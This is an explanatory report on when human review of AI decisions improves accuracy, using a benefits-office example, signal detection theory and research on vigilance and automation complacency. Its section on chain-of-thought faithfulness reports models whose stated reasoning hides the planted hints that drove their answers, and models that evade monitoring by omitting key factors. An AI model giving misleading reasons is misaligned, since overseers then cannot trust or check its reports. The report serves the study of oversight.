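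Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models. If an officer asks a chatbot for a second opinion on the software's recommendation, the chatbot could repeat the software's mistake.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies made more similar forecasting errors than people typically do. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The correlation remained high after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

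Voting among many models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, against 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the others outvoted it too often. Zöller and colleagues had better results with their five models, whose combined list of five diagnoses was more likely to include the correct one than any single model's list. A second model can therefore help, but an agency should measure how much on its own cases, because coming from a different company is weak evidence that the model's errors are independent.

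### Predicting where a model will fail

Differences between human and machine errors also make review harder, because an officer rarely has time to redo every decision. Suppose the software got 20 of the 100 files wrong and the officer can reopen only 20. If nothing about a file reveals whether the software got it wrong, the officer will find only about four of the errors on average. To do better, the officer needs some idea of which claims the software handles badly.

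People usually judge a colleague's competence from a few examples. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do the same with language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, since few people see a connection between, for example, a question about a sitcom and one about arithmetic. Wrong answers changed people's expectations more often than right ones did. People also tended to assume that a model that failed an easy question would fail a harder one.

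These are sensible assumptions about people, but they can mislead a reviewer about a model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees it solve the advanced problems will probably trust it with all of mathematics, and may get worse results than someone who has a model that can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that. The researchers also found real examples, such as Llama 2 correctly tracking footballers as they swapped positions, then failing an almost identical problem.

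The researchers trained a small language model to imitate the participants' revisions and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight models. GPT-4 fitted these expectations best if people relied on a model whenever they were more than 50% confident in it. It fitted them worst if mistakes were so serious that people required 99% confidence, because its good answers led people to trust it too much on other questions. But the differences at 99% were small, with scores from 0.379 to 0.392, and all eight models are now obsolete. The ranking matters less than the evidence that people generalise in consistent ways, and that a model's abilities may not follow the same pattern.

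People also expect machines' abilities to be more even than those of other people. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 participants answered trivia questions on four topics and estimated how well a partner had done. Those who received no feedback thought an AI partner had answered three more questions correctly in each set of 12 than they had, compared with 0.8 more for a human partner. Feedback quickly made the estimates more accurate. But after 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above human partners who had done equally well.

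Recent models still perform unevenly on similar problems. The problems in *Humanity's First Exam* come in groups of four that require the same skill and differ only in details such as names or layout. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one problem and solved the other three on all six attempts. Problems that all four human testers had solved were no easier for the models than problems that one tester had missed. An officer who saw the software handle three similar claims correctly would have little reason to be confident about the fourth.

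Human judgments of difficulty are more useful over a wider range of tasks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that tasks easy for people are generally easy for models too, but that no level of difficulty was low enough to guarantee correct answers. In *SciPredict* (2026), which asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments, experts' difficulty ratings were a better guide to where the models would succeed than the models' own confidence. The easy problems in *Humanity's First Exam* cover too narrow a range to reveal such a trend. An officer can therefore reasonably give more attention to claims that look difficult, but cannot assume that the easy ones are correct.

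Records of past failures may be a better guide than intuition to where models will fail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, different models often failed on the same problem within a group, and in one group 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one. Testers can find such problems in advance, even when nobody can explain why they are hard.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

The officer could also use a language model's written reasoning to decide where to look, if that reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful. They have mostly tested the faithfulness of the chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before answering.

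In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how they reach their answers. They altered the reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, and checked whether the final answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model was probably not relying on the altered step. The models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and little in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

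Another method is to plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, who suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the multiple-choice options. These changes altered the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the method to models trained to reason at length. In cases where a planted hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In a benefits office, a caseworker's note reading "probably fraud" might determine a model's recommendation while the model's written reasons discuss only a bank deposit.

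Planted hints are artificial, so these figures do not show how often reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) discusses another warning sign, in which a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and argues differently for each. It found that models trained to reason were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites further evidence of that improvement. It also describes research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left important factors out of their reasoning.

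*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes testing a model's stated reasoning by changing the factor it called decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If software recommends suspending a payment because of a deposit, an officer could remove the deposit from a copy of the file and run the software again on that copy. An unchanged recommendation would suggest that it depended on something else. The test applies Selbst and Barocas's standard for understanding a model.

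People also misreport their reasons. In one study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of why someone would act that way, rather than by observing their own thinking.

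An agency cannot assume that an officer's written reasons are more faithful than a model's. But it has more experience of how officers go wrong, and it can question them, retrain them and hold them responsible. Even a faithful explanation can persuade someone to accept a wrong answer, so reading a model's reasons may not make reviewers more accurate.

### Teaching people what a machine has learned

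Teaching can close some of the gap between human and machine knowledge, and the best evidence comes from chess. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in its internal calculations in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that a different chess network became less human-like in its later layers. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers that account for its strongest play.

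Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for concepts that were new to human chess and that another program could learn from examples. They then taught some of these concepts to four grandmasters, players of the highest rank. Each grandmaster first solved positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concept. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

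With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. The researchers also chose teachable concepts, which leaves out whatever in AlphaZero's play is hardest for people to grasp. Grandmasters have spent years studying chess, whereas a benefits officer may get an afternoon's training on new software.

The study measured whether the grandmasters could find AlphaZero's moves, not whether they could recognise its mistakes. Learning a machine's concepts should help reviewers accept correct answers that look strange, so they would wrongly override the machine less often. But it could also lead them to make the same mistakes as the machine, and so catch fewer of its errors. To help reviewers catch more errors, training would need to cover cases where the machine fails as well as the patterns it uses successfully.

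## A worked model of when review improves on the machine

When training lowers both the catch rate and the false override rate, its effect on accuracy depends on how often the software is wrong. A short calculation gives the error rate above which training reduces accuracy.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose the benefits software chooses between paying and suspending each claim, and an officer reviews every choice. Let *e* be the share of claims that the software gets wrong, *h* the officer's catch rate and *f* the officer's false override rate. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one, and overriding a right one always produces a wrong one. Correct decisions therefore come either from right answers that the officer leaves alone or from wrong answers that the officer overrides:

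accuracy after review = (1 − e)(1 − f) + eh

Without review, accuracy is 1 − e. Review changes it by eh − (1 − e)f, so review helps only if eh is larger than (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives the condition in terms of the software's error rate:

e > f / (f + h)

In this model, an officer reviews 1,000 claims decided by software, correcting 60% of its wrong answers and overriding 5% of its right ones. If the software gets 200 claims wrong, the officer corrects 120 and wrongly overrides 40 of the 800 right answers. Errors fall from 200 to 120, and accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. If a better version gets only 20 claims wrong, the same officer corrects 12 and wrongly overrides 49 of the 980 right answers. Errors rise from 20 to 57, and accuracy falls from 98% to 94.3%. The officer's review reduces errors only when the software's error rate is above 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%.

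The officer is just as careful in both cases but has more right answers to wrongly override in the second. With accurate software, a low false override rate therefore matters more than a high catch rate. An officer who caught every error but overrode 5% of right answers would still lower accuracy whenever the software's error rate was below 4.8%. At an error rate of 2%, the officer who catches 60% of errors would lower accuracy by overriding more than about 1.2% of right answers.

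*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy. The officer reviewing the better software detects most of its errors but still makes the decisions worse. Some formal work rules out this possibility by assumption. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for example, deliberately treats reviewers as always correct to study other parts of the problem. This means a catch rate of 100% and no false overrides, so the break-even error rate is zero and review can never make decisions worse.

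Agencies rarely know their reviewers' rates. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* notes that there is no general assessment of how reliable human overseers are. According to Langer, Lazar and Baum in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, regulators who want to check a particular office must choose between simple checklists, which may not work, and expensive tests with real reviewers.

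An easier way for an agency to learn whether review helps is to investigate its overrides. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which concerns voting among language models, calculates the change in accuracy the same way, as the number of overrides that correct an error minus the number that create one, divided by the number of cases. In a two-way decision, review therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. The officer in the example is right in 120 of 160 overrides with the older software (75%) but in only 12 of 61 with the newer one (20%). Somebody has to find out afterwards who was right, which may be difficult once the agency has paid a claim and closed the file.

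### When some errors cost more than others

Weighting errors by the harm they do is easier with one kind of recommendation at a time, because missing a wrong recommendation to suspend harms an honest claimant, while missing a wrong recommendation to pay lets a fraud through. Suppose the software recommends suspending 1,000 claims and is wrong about 20. Suppose also that the agency considers suspending an honest claimant 50 times worse than paying a fraudulent one. A missed error is then 50 times as bad as a false override.

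If the officer approves everything, the 20 wrongful suspensions cost 20 × 50 = 1,000 units, or 1.0 per claim. If the officer reviews the claims with the same catch and false override rates as before, eight wrongful suspensions remain and cost 400 units. The 49 fraudulent payments add 49 units, for a total of 449, or about 0.45 per claim. Review therefore more than halves the cost, even though it lowers accuracy.

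If *C* is the cost of a missed error relative to a false override, the general formula is:

expected cost after review = e(1 − h)C + (1 − e)f

Review improves on the machine when C is greater than (1 − e)f / (eh), which is about 4.1 here. The agency could also ignore the software and pay all 1,000 claims, at a cost of 0.98 per claim. This costs slightly less than approving every suspension, so at this ratio the recommendations are useful only because an officer checks them. The argument for review therefore depends heavily on the figure of 50.

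The officer's time costs money as well. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that includes it. If an output has probability *q* of being right, an error costs *L*, a review costs *c* and a reviewed output still has probability *r* of being wrong, then review pays when:

q < 1 − r − c/L

With the older software, q is 0.80 and r is 0.12. If each review costs £20, the agency spends £2,000 on 100 claims and avoids eight errors, so review is worthwhile only if a wrong decision costs more than £250. According to the paper, a fuller calculation might need to include delays, differences in skill between reviewers, and errors that reviewers and the software both make.

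### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to override

An officer can raise the catch rate simply by overriding more often, but this also raises the false override rate. Signal detection theory separates this readiness to override from the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Psychologists developed it to study how people detect faint signals, such as a quiet tone in noise.

The theory assumes that each output gives the officer an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the officer overrides whenever the suspicion passes a certain threshold. The officer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and right outputs make, measured in standard deviations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory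 to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas for sensitivity and for the position of the threshold, called the criterion:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

criterion = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. For the officer in the example, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.05) is about −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9. The criterion is about 0.7, and its positive sign means the officer leans towards leaving outputs unchanged.

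Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study oversight. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either sensitivity to these errors or readiness to report them. The distinction matters when an agency chooses a remedy. A memo telling officers to be more sceptical may only lower their threshold for reporting an error, so that they catch more errors but also override more correct outputs. Giving them the claimant's bank letters should increase their sensitivity (d′).

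In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) separated threshold from sensitivity in an experiment that resembled review, though the decisions came from a panel of supervisors instead of software. Participants learned a rule for deciding which employees deserved a pay rise, based on three performance scores, then flagged any of the panel's decisions that might be biased. They flagged refusals more readily than approvals. Whether a decision harmed the employee had a large effect on their threshold for flagging it but only a small effect on their sensitivity. An officer might similarly reverse a suspension more readily than a payment without being much better at recognising which suspensions are wrong.

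The theory also gives the best threshold, expressed as how many times likelier the evidence must be with a wrong output than with a right one. This is the test applied earlier to the bank letter, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* states it in a form that, for the costs used here, reduces to:

required likelihood ratio = [(1 − e) / e] × (cost of a false override / cost of a missed error)

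When the software is wrong on 20% of claims and all errors cost the same, the required ratio is 4. The example officer's threshold is about 3.7, which is almost ideal. When the software is wrong on 2%, the required ratio rises to 49. An officer with the same d′ should then override so rarely that they catch only 14% of errors and override about 0.1% of right answers. Accuracy would be 98.1%, compared with 98% without review.

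An officer who uses the best threshold therefore never makes accuracy worse, as the theoretical argument for extra information implies, but can add almost nothing to very accurate software. The officer can help more when the two kinds of mistake have unequal costs. If a missed error costs 50 times as much as a false override, the required ratio falls to just below 1, and the same officer should catch 83% of errors while overriding 17% of right answers. The cost per claim would be 0.34 instead of 0.45. Accuracy would fall to about 83%, however, so an agency that judged the officer by accuracy would discourage the use of this lower-cost threshold.

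These figures assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width and that the officer knows the software's error rate. They also assume that d′ stays at 1.9 when the software improves, but the remaining errors may well be harder to spot because developers tend to remove obvious mistakes first.

A reviewer's catch rate also depends on how often they disagree with the machine and how often they then stick to their own answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) model advice-taking this way in *Beyond AI advice*. In the earlier example, the officer and the software each judge 80 of 100 claims correctly, and both are wrong on the same seven. The officer therefore privately disagrees with 13 of the software's 20 errors and 13 of its 80 right answers. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the average person kept their own answer in 80% of disagreements when the advice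 was wrong and 66% when it was right. If the officer does the same, review corrects about ten errors and creates about nine, raising accuracy from 80% to just under 82%.

### A limit on combining two judgments

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no sensible rule for settling disagreements between human and machine, such as following whichever is more confident, avoids these losses in every situation.

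Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns decisions between two options by two or more agents, which may be people or machines. Each agent gives a probability, such as a 40% chance that a claim is fraudulent, and each is calibrated, so 40% of the claims it rates at 40% are fraudulent. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into one decision, and the aim is to make as few errors as possible. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate agent, which is a low standard. They show that the only reliable rules essentially always follow the same agent, except that they may follow another agent who is completely certain.

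The construction in their proof yields a small example. Suppose an officer and the software assess 32 claims as follows.

| Number of claims | Truth | Officer's estimate of fraud | Software's estimate of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | honest | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | fraudulent | 40% | 100% |
| 27 | fraudulent | 100% | 90% |

The officer and the software are both calibrated. Of the five claims that the officer rates at 40%, two are fraudulent, and of the 30 that the software rates at 90%, 27 are. Alone, the officer would pay those five claims and make two errors, while the software would suspend every claim and make three. A rule of following whichever is more confident also makes three errors, because it follows the software on the three honest claims. If another 32 claims are added with the officer's and the software's estimates swapped, each would make five errors alone across all 64 claims.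 The rule would make six, as would averaging the two estimates.

The software's 90% estimate is accurate overall but misleading when the officer says 40%, because every claim with that pair of estimates is honest. Neither one's record alone shows this, but an agency could find it by keeping records of past disagreements. Peng and colleagues identify such joint data as one way around the theorem. Another is to combine independent judgments. If several people make unrelated errors and are each right more often than not, a majority vote improves on any one of them. But an agency cannot assume that an officer and software err independently.

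The theorem shows that every rule outside the exceptions does worse than everyone involved on some set of cases. Such cases may be rare in practice, so it does not imply that collaboration usually fails. Nor does it cover other measures of success. For instance, averaging is safe if the aim is to minimise the squared error of the probability estimates. Decisions with more than two answers remain an open question. The exception for certainty supports a modest form of review, in which the officer overrides the software only when it makes an obvious mistake, as in Meehl's broken-leg case. But high confidence is not enough for the guarantee, and people who feel certain are sometimes wrong.

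### What a reviewer needs

The formulas take the catch rate as given. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to reduce a system's risks at all. They list four conditions:

- causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
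- self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

A stop button that doesn't work gives the overseer no causal power, and neither does an override that the agency ignores by default. Self-control fails if the work is so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. As an example of bad intentions, Sterz and colleagues describe a racist overseeing university admissions who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. They argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

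This account fits how responsible study participants felt. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash if they had not had a meaningful choice. An agency that gives an officer a button but no practical alternative to pressing it may lose the officer's sense of responsibility as well as their judgment.

The conditions can help an agency find out why review fails. If officers recognise wrong scores but do not override them, the agency should look at their power or incentives instead of giving them more information. Sterz and colleagues suggest, for example, that an officer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding when the reasons are hard to put into words. Accountability can otherwise encourage people to pay attention. But the conditions do not specify how much knowledge or power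 is enough, which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave to the context. The officer with a 60% catch rate might appear to meet all four conditions, yet would still lower the accuracy of software that is wrong on 2% of claims.

Meeting the conditions can also become harder as the software improves. The "control problem" is the tendency of people in charge of a reliable but imperfect machine to become complacent, over-reliant or too hesitant to challenge it. This can happen because the machine works too fast or in too complicated a way for anyone to follow, or because people stop paying attention when almost nothing goes wrong, trust the machine instead of checking it, or lose the skills needed to take over through disuse. The problem largely disappears if the machine fails often, because people keep watching it, or if it almost never fails, because there is little to catch.

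In the model, the control problem means that *h* falls as *e* falls. If the officer's catch rate dropped from 60% to 30% while the false override rate stayed at 5%, the break-even error rate would rise from 7.7% to about 14%. But a complacent officer may also override fewer right answers. If both rates halved, the break-even error rate would stay the same, and review would have less effect in either direction.

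One proposed remedy is to use a less reliable machine, which keeps people alert. In the model, this can lower accuracy. Software that is wrong on 20% of claims reaches 88% accuracy with the example officer reviewing it, whereas software that is wrong on 2% reaches 98% without review. Even if missed errors count as 50 times worse, the weighted error score per claim is about 4.0 for the weaker software with review and 1.0 for the better software without it. A weak tool makes more sense where a person would decide anyway and the tool supplies information that the person lacks.

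The alternative is to pay supervisors to stay vigilant, but according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), Bastani and Cachon have shown that the pay needed rises as an AI system becomes more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that even motivated reviewers have limited capacity. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

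### Where the person's answer enters the process

The model so far describes an officer who checks a finished answer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to compare this arrangement with others. It treats the software as an "oracle machine", a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, in this case a person, and continue with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, which excludes questions asked for show.

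In trivial monitoring, the person answers no real questions and can only let the program finish or stop it. In an endpoint action, the person answers one real question at the end, and that answer becomes the result. In an involved interaction, the person answers several real questions along the way, and the program computes further after each answer. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate these with software that plans a car journey. It might offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work with the driver from the start on when to leave, where to stop and what kind of road to take.

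The accuracy formula fits an endpoint action, in which the officer chooses between "pay" and "suspend". It does not fit trivial monitoring, because stopping the software prevents a wrong decision but leaves the claim for somebody to settle. In an involved interaction, the officer may have changed the software's answer before there was any output to override, so the catch rate does not measure what the officer contributes.

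Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interactions have the most potential for safety, partly because each question reveals something about what the program is doing. But responsibility is harder to assign when the person and the program have both shaped the result at many points. They also recognise that mathematically equivalent arrangements can be very different for people. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions is equivalent to choosing from a list of more than a million options, but nobody could use the list. Their scheme establishes how much influence a person can have, not how well the person will use it, so an officer who answered every question by tossing a coin would count as fully involved.

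### What the formulas leave out

Each quantity in the model depends on a ground truth. Suppose the software recommends suspending a payment under the ordinary rules, and the officer pays because the claimant is caring for a dying parent. This is a false override if the agency's standard is strict application of the rules, but a catch if the standard allows for hardship. Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that somebody must choose a standard of fairness before signal detection theory can be used to study unfairness. Once the agency has chosen a standard, it can calculate the officer's rates, but it cannot use them to establish that the standard is a good one. The same difficulty applies to fairness and accountability, which the EDPS includes in its test of effective oversight.

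Legitimacy, meaning the right to make a decision that others ought to accept, depends partly on who decides and by what procedure. An officer who makes a private contractor's software more accurate does not make its decisions legitimate if the officer cannot question the contractor's definition of hardship. An elected council might reasonably keep the final decision for itself even when the formula predicts that doing so will slightly reduce accuracy.

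The formulas also leave out dignity, accountability and usefully slowing the system down, all of which AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, lists as roles of human review. If an officer spends 20 minutes listening to a claimant and then rightly confirms the suspension, the formulas count only the cost of the officer's time.

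## Laboratory research on attention and monitoring

The share of errors that a reviewer catches can fall during a shift, and it depends partly on how common errors are. Psychologists have studied both effects since the Second World War, mostly with people who watch dials, radar screens and X-ray images. Much of this work concerns operators who monitor a machine for hours, so it applies only partly to a benefits officer reading files.

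### The clock test

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why trained observers on patrol aircraft were missing German submarines on their radar. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one step each second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip.

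Although the task was easy, people's accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written for the US National Academies. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, at least half of the loss came in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also tested changes to the routine. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. A telephone message urging people to try harder improved performance sharply, although waiting for the call had made it worse. In another version, a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, where participants had been told to expect more signals, but this did not make them more vigilant.

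Tests that look more like real work give mixed results. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 52 people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours. The display always showed 16 targets, and ten times every half hour the letters and numbers beside one of them changed. People took longer to notice the changes as the session went on. But *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments with between six and 36 sources to watch, in which performance declined little or not at all over several hours. People missed signals throughout, so performance can be poor even when it doesn't decline.

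Researchers disagree about whether tired observers become less sensitive to signals or adopt a stricter threshold for reporting them. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this dispute through 75 years of experiments. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity usually fell. Critics replied that the fall could be an artefact of the standard formula for sensitivity. Observers in these tests raise hardly any false alarms, so when they become more reluctant to respond, their catch rate drops but their false alarm rate has almost no room to fall. The formula then registers a loss of sensitivity even if sensitivity hasn't changed.

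The critics tested this by asking people to watch for words that named four-legged animals. For one group, they added the names of some other creatures, which were easier to confuse with the targets and so produced more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to these similar words, they found that the threshold for responding had become stricter but sensitivity had not changed.

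An observer may also stop paying attention for a while and so report nothing. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent studies point more consistently to such lapses and to stricter thresholds than to lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think a loss of sensitivity should not be ruled out in every task. The cause matters in a benefits office because an officer who has become reluctant to override has at least read the file, unlike one whose mind has wandered.

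### Missing what is rare

In the clock test, the signal disappears after a moment. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner studied a task closer to file review, in which each image stayed on the screen until the participant decided. Participants looked for tools in cluttered images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

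People miss rare targets mainly because they require stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed for the analysis.

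The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and so were told repeatedly that there had been nothing to find. A benefits officer seldom learns whether an approval was correct, so these experiments may overstate the effect on file review. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to include borderline members of a category when clear ones became rare. An officer who rarely sees a clearly wrong recommendation might likewise start objecting to doubtful ones, which would raise the false override rate.

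People missed some of the targets in these experiments because they pressed the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the tool search with 20 people and gave half of them a key for correcting their previous answer. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 10% of the tools without the key and 4% with it. When 2% of the images contained one, they missed 31% without the key and 10% with it. Many had evidently noticed the tool just after pressing the button for "absent". Fleck and Mitroff expected this to be less of a problem in radiology, where a reader might spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, compared with under three seconds per image in the experiment.

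However, radiologists seem to miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 specialists at an American hospital over nine months. Half of these showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that only about 1% of all the mammograms the specialists read showed cancer. The specialists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The false positive rate rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be chance.

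Besides seeing cancer more often in the laboratory than in the clinic, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. The error rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a stricter threshold may not explain the whole gap. Interruptions or hurry could explain some of it. Evans and colleagues argue that a better design is impossible in practice, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer.

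People may miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people played a game that involved searching for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), which reports the study, says that most radiology and security searches are for things this rare. Particular software errors may be just as rare. A program that is wrong on 2% of claims might make any one kind of mistake only once in several thousand claims.

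Not every experiment finds the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. The cause is also less settled than the meta-analysis suggests. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. This is hard to distinguish from a very strict threshold, since both lead people to keep answering "absent". *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success.

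### The ironies of automation

These experiments involve no automation, but automation often leaves people with this kind of work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft.

Bainbridge described designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them. The designers' own mistakes become a new source of failure. They also leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

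People are bad at monitoring, as Mackworth had shown. An automatic alarm can do it instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Taking over from the automation is even harder, because it requires skills that operators no longer get to practise and an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has only been monitoring must build that picture during an emergency, when time is shortest.

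Early automated plants avoided some of this trouble because their operators had learned the job by hand, an experience their successors would not have. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most reliable systems, which almost never need a person, may require the most spending on training. Studies of clinics have since tried to measure this loss of skill.

Bainbridge also argued that if an organisation uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, or processes more facts more quickly, a person has no obvious way to check those decisions as they are made. A reviewer in this position can judge only whether a result looks acceptable. If the reviewer and the computer disagree, the reason for installing the computer is also a reason to doubt the reviewer. Grove and Meehl reached a similar conclusion about experts and formulas.

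Bainbridge argues from experience and earlier research, and her paper reports no experiment. It does not establish how often operators fail or how much practice they need. She also assumes that the operator will have to take over. Unlike a pilot in flight, a benefits officer can often set a doubtful claim aside until the next day.

### Complacency and automation bias

Ten years later, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people watch an automatic system while doing other work. They asked 40 people to run a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participant was supposed to notice.

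The automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants with the constant routine detected about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for those with the variable routine. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they detected failures very well whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

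The second experiment suggests that people missed the failures because they were attending to the steering and fuel, not because the failures were hard to see. Researchers call this automation complacency. The finding is awkward for agencies because they want software that performs consistently and officers who have plenty to do.

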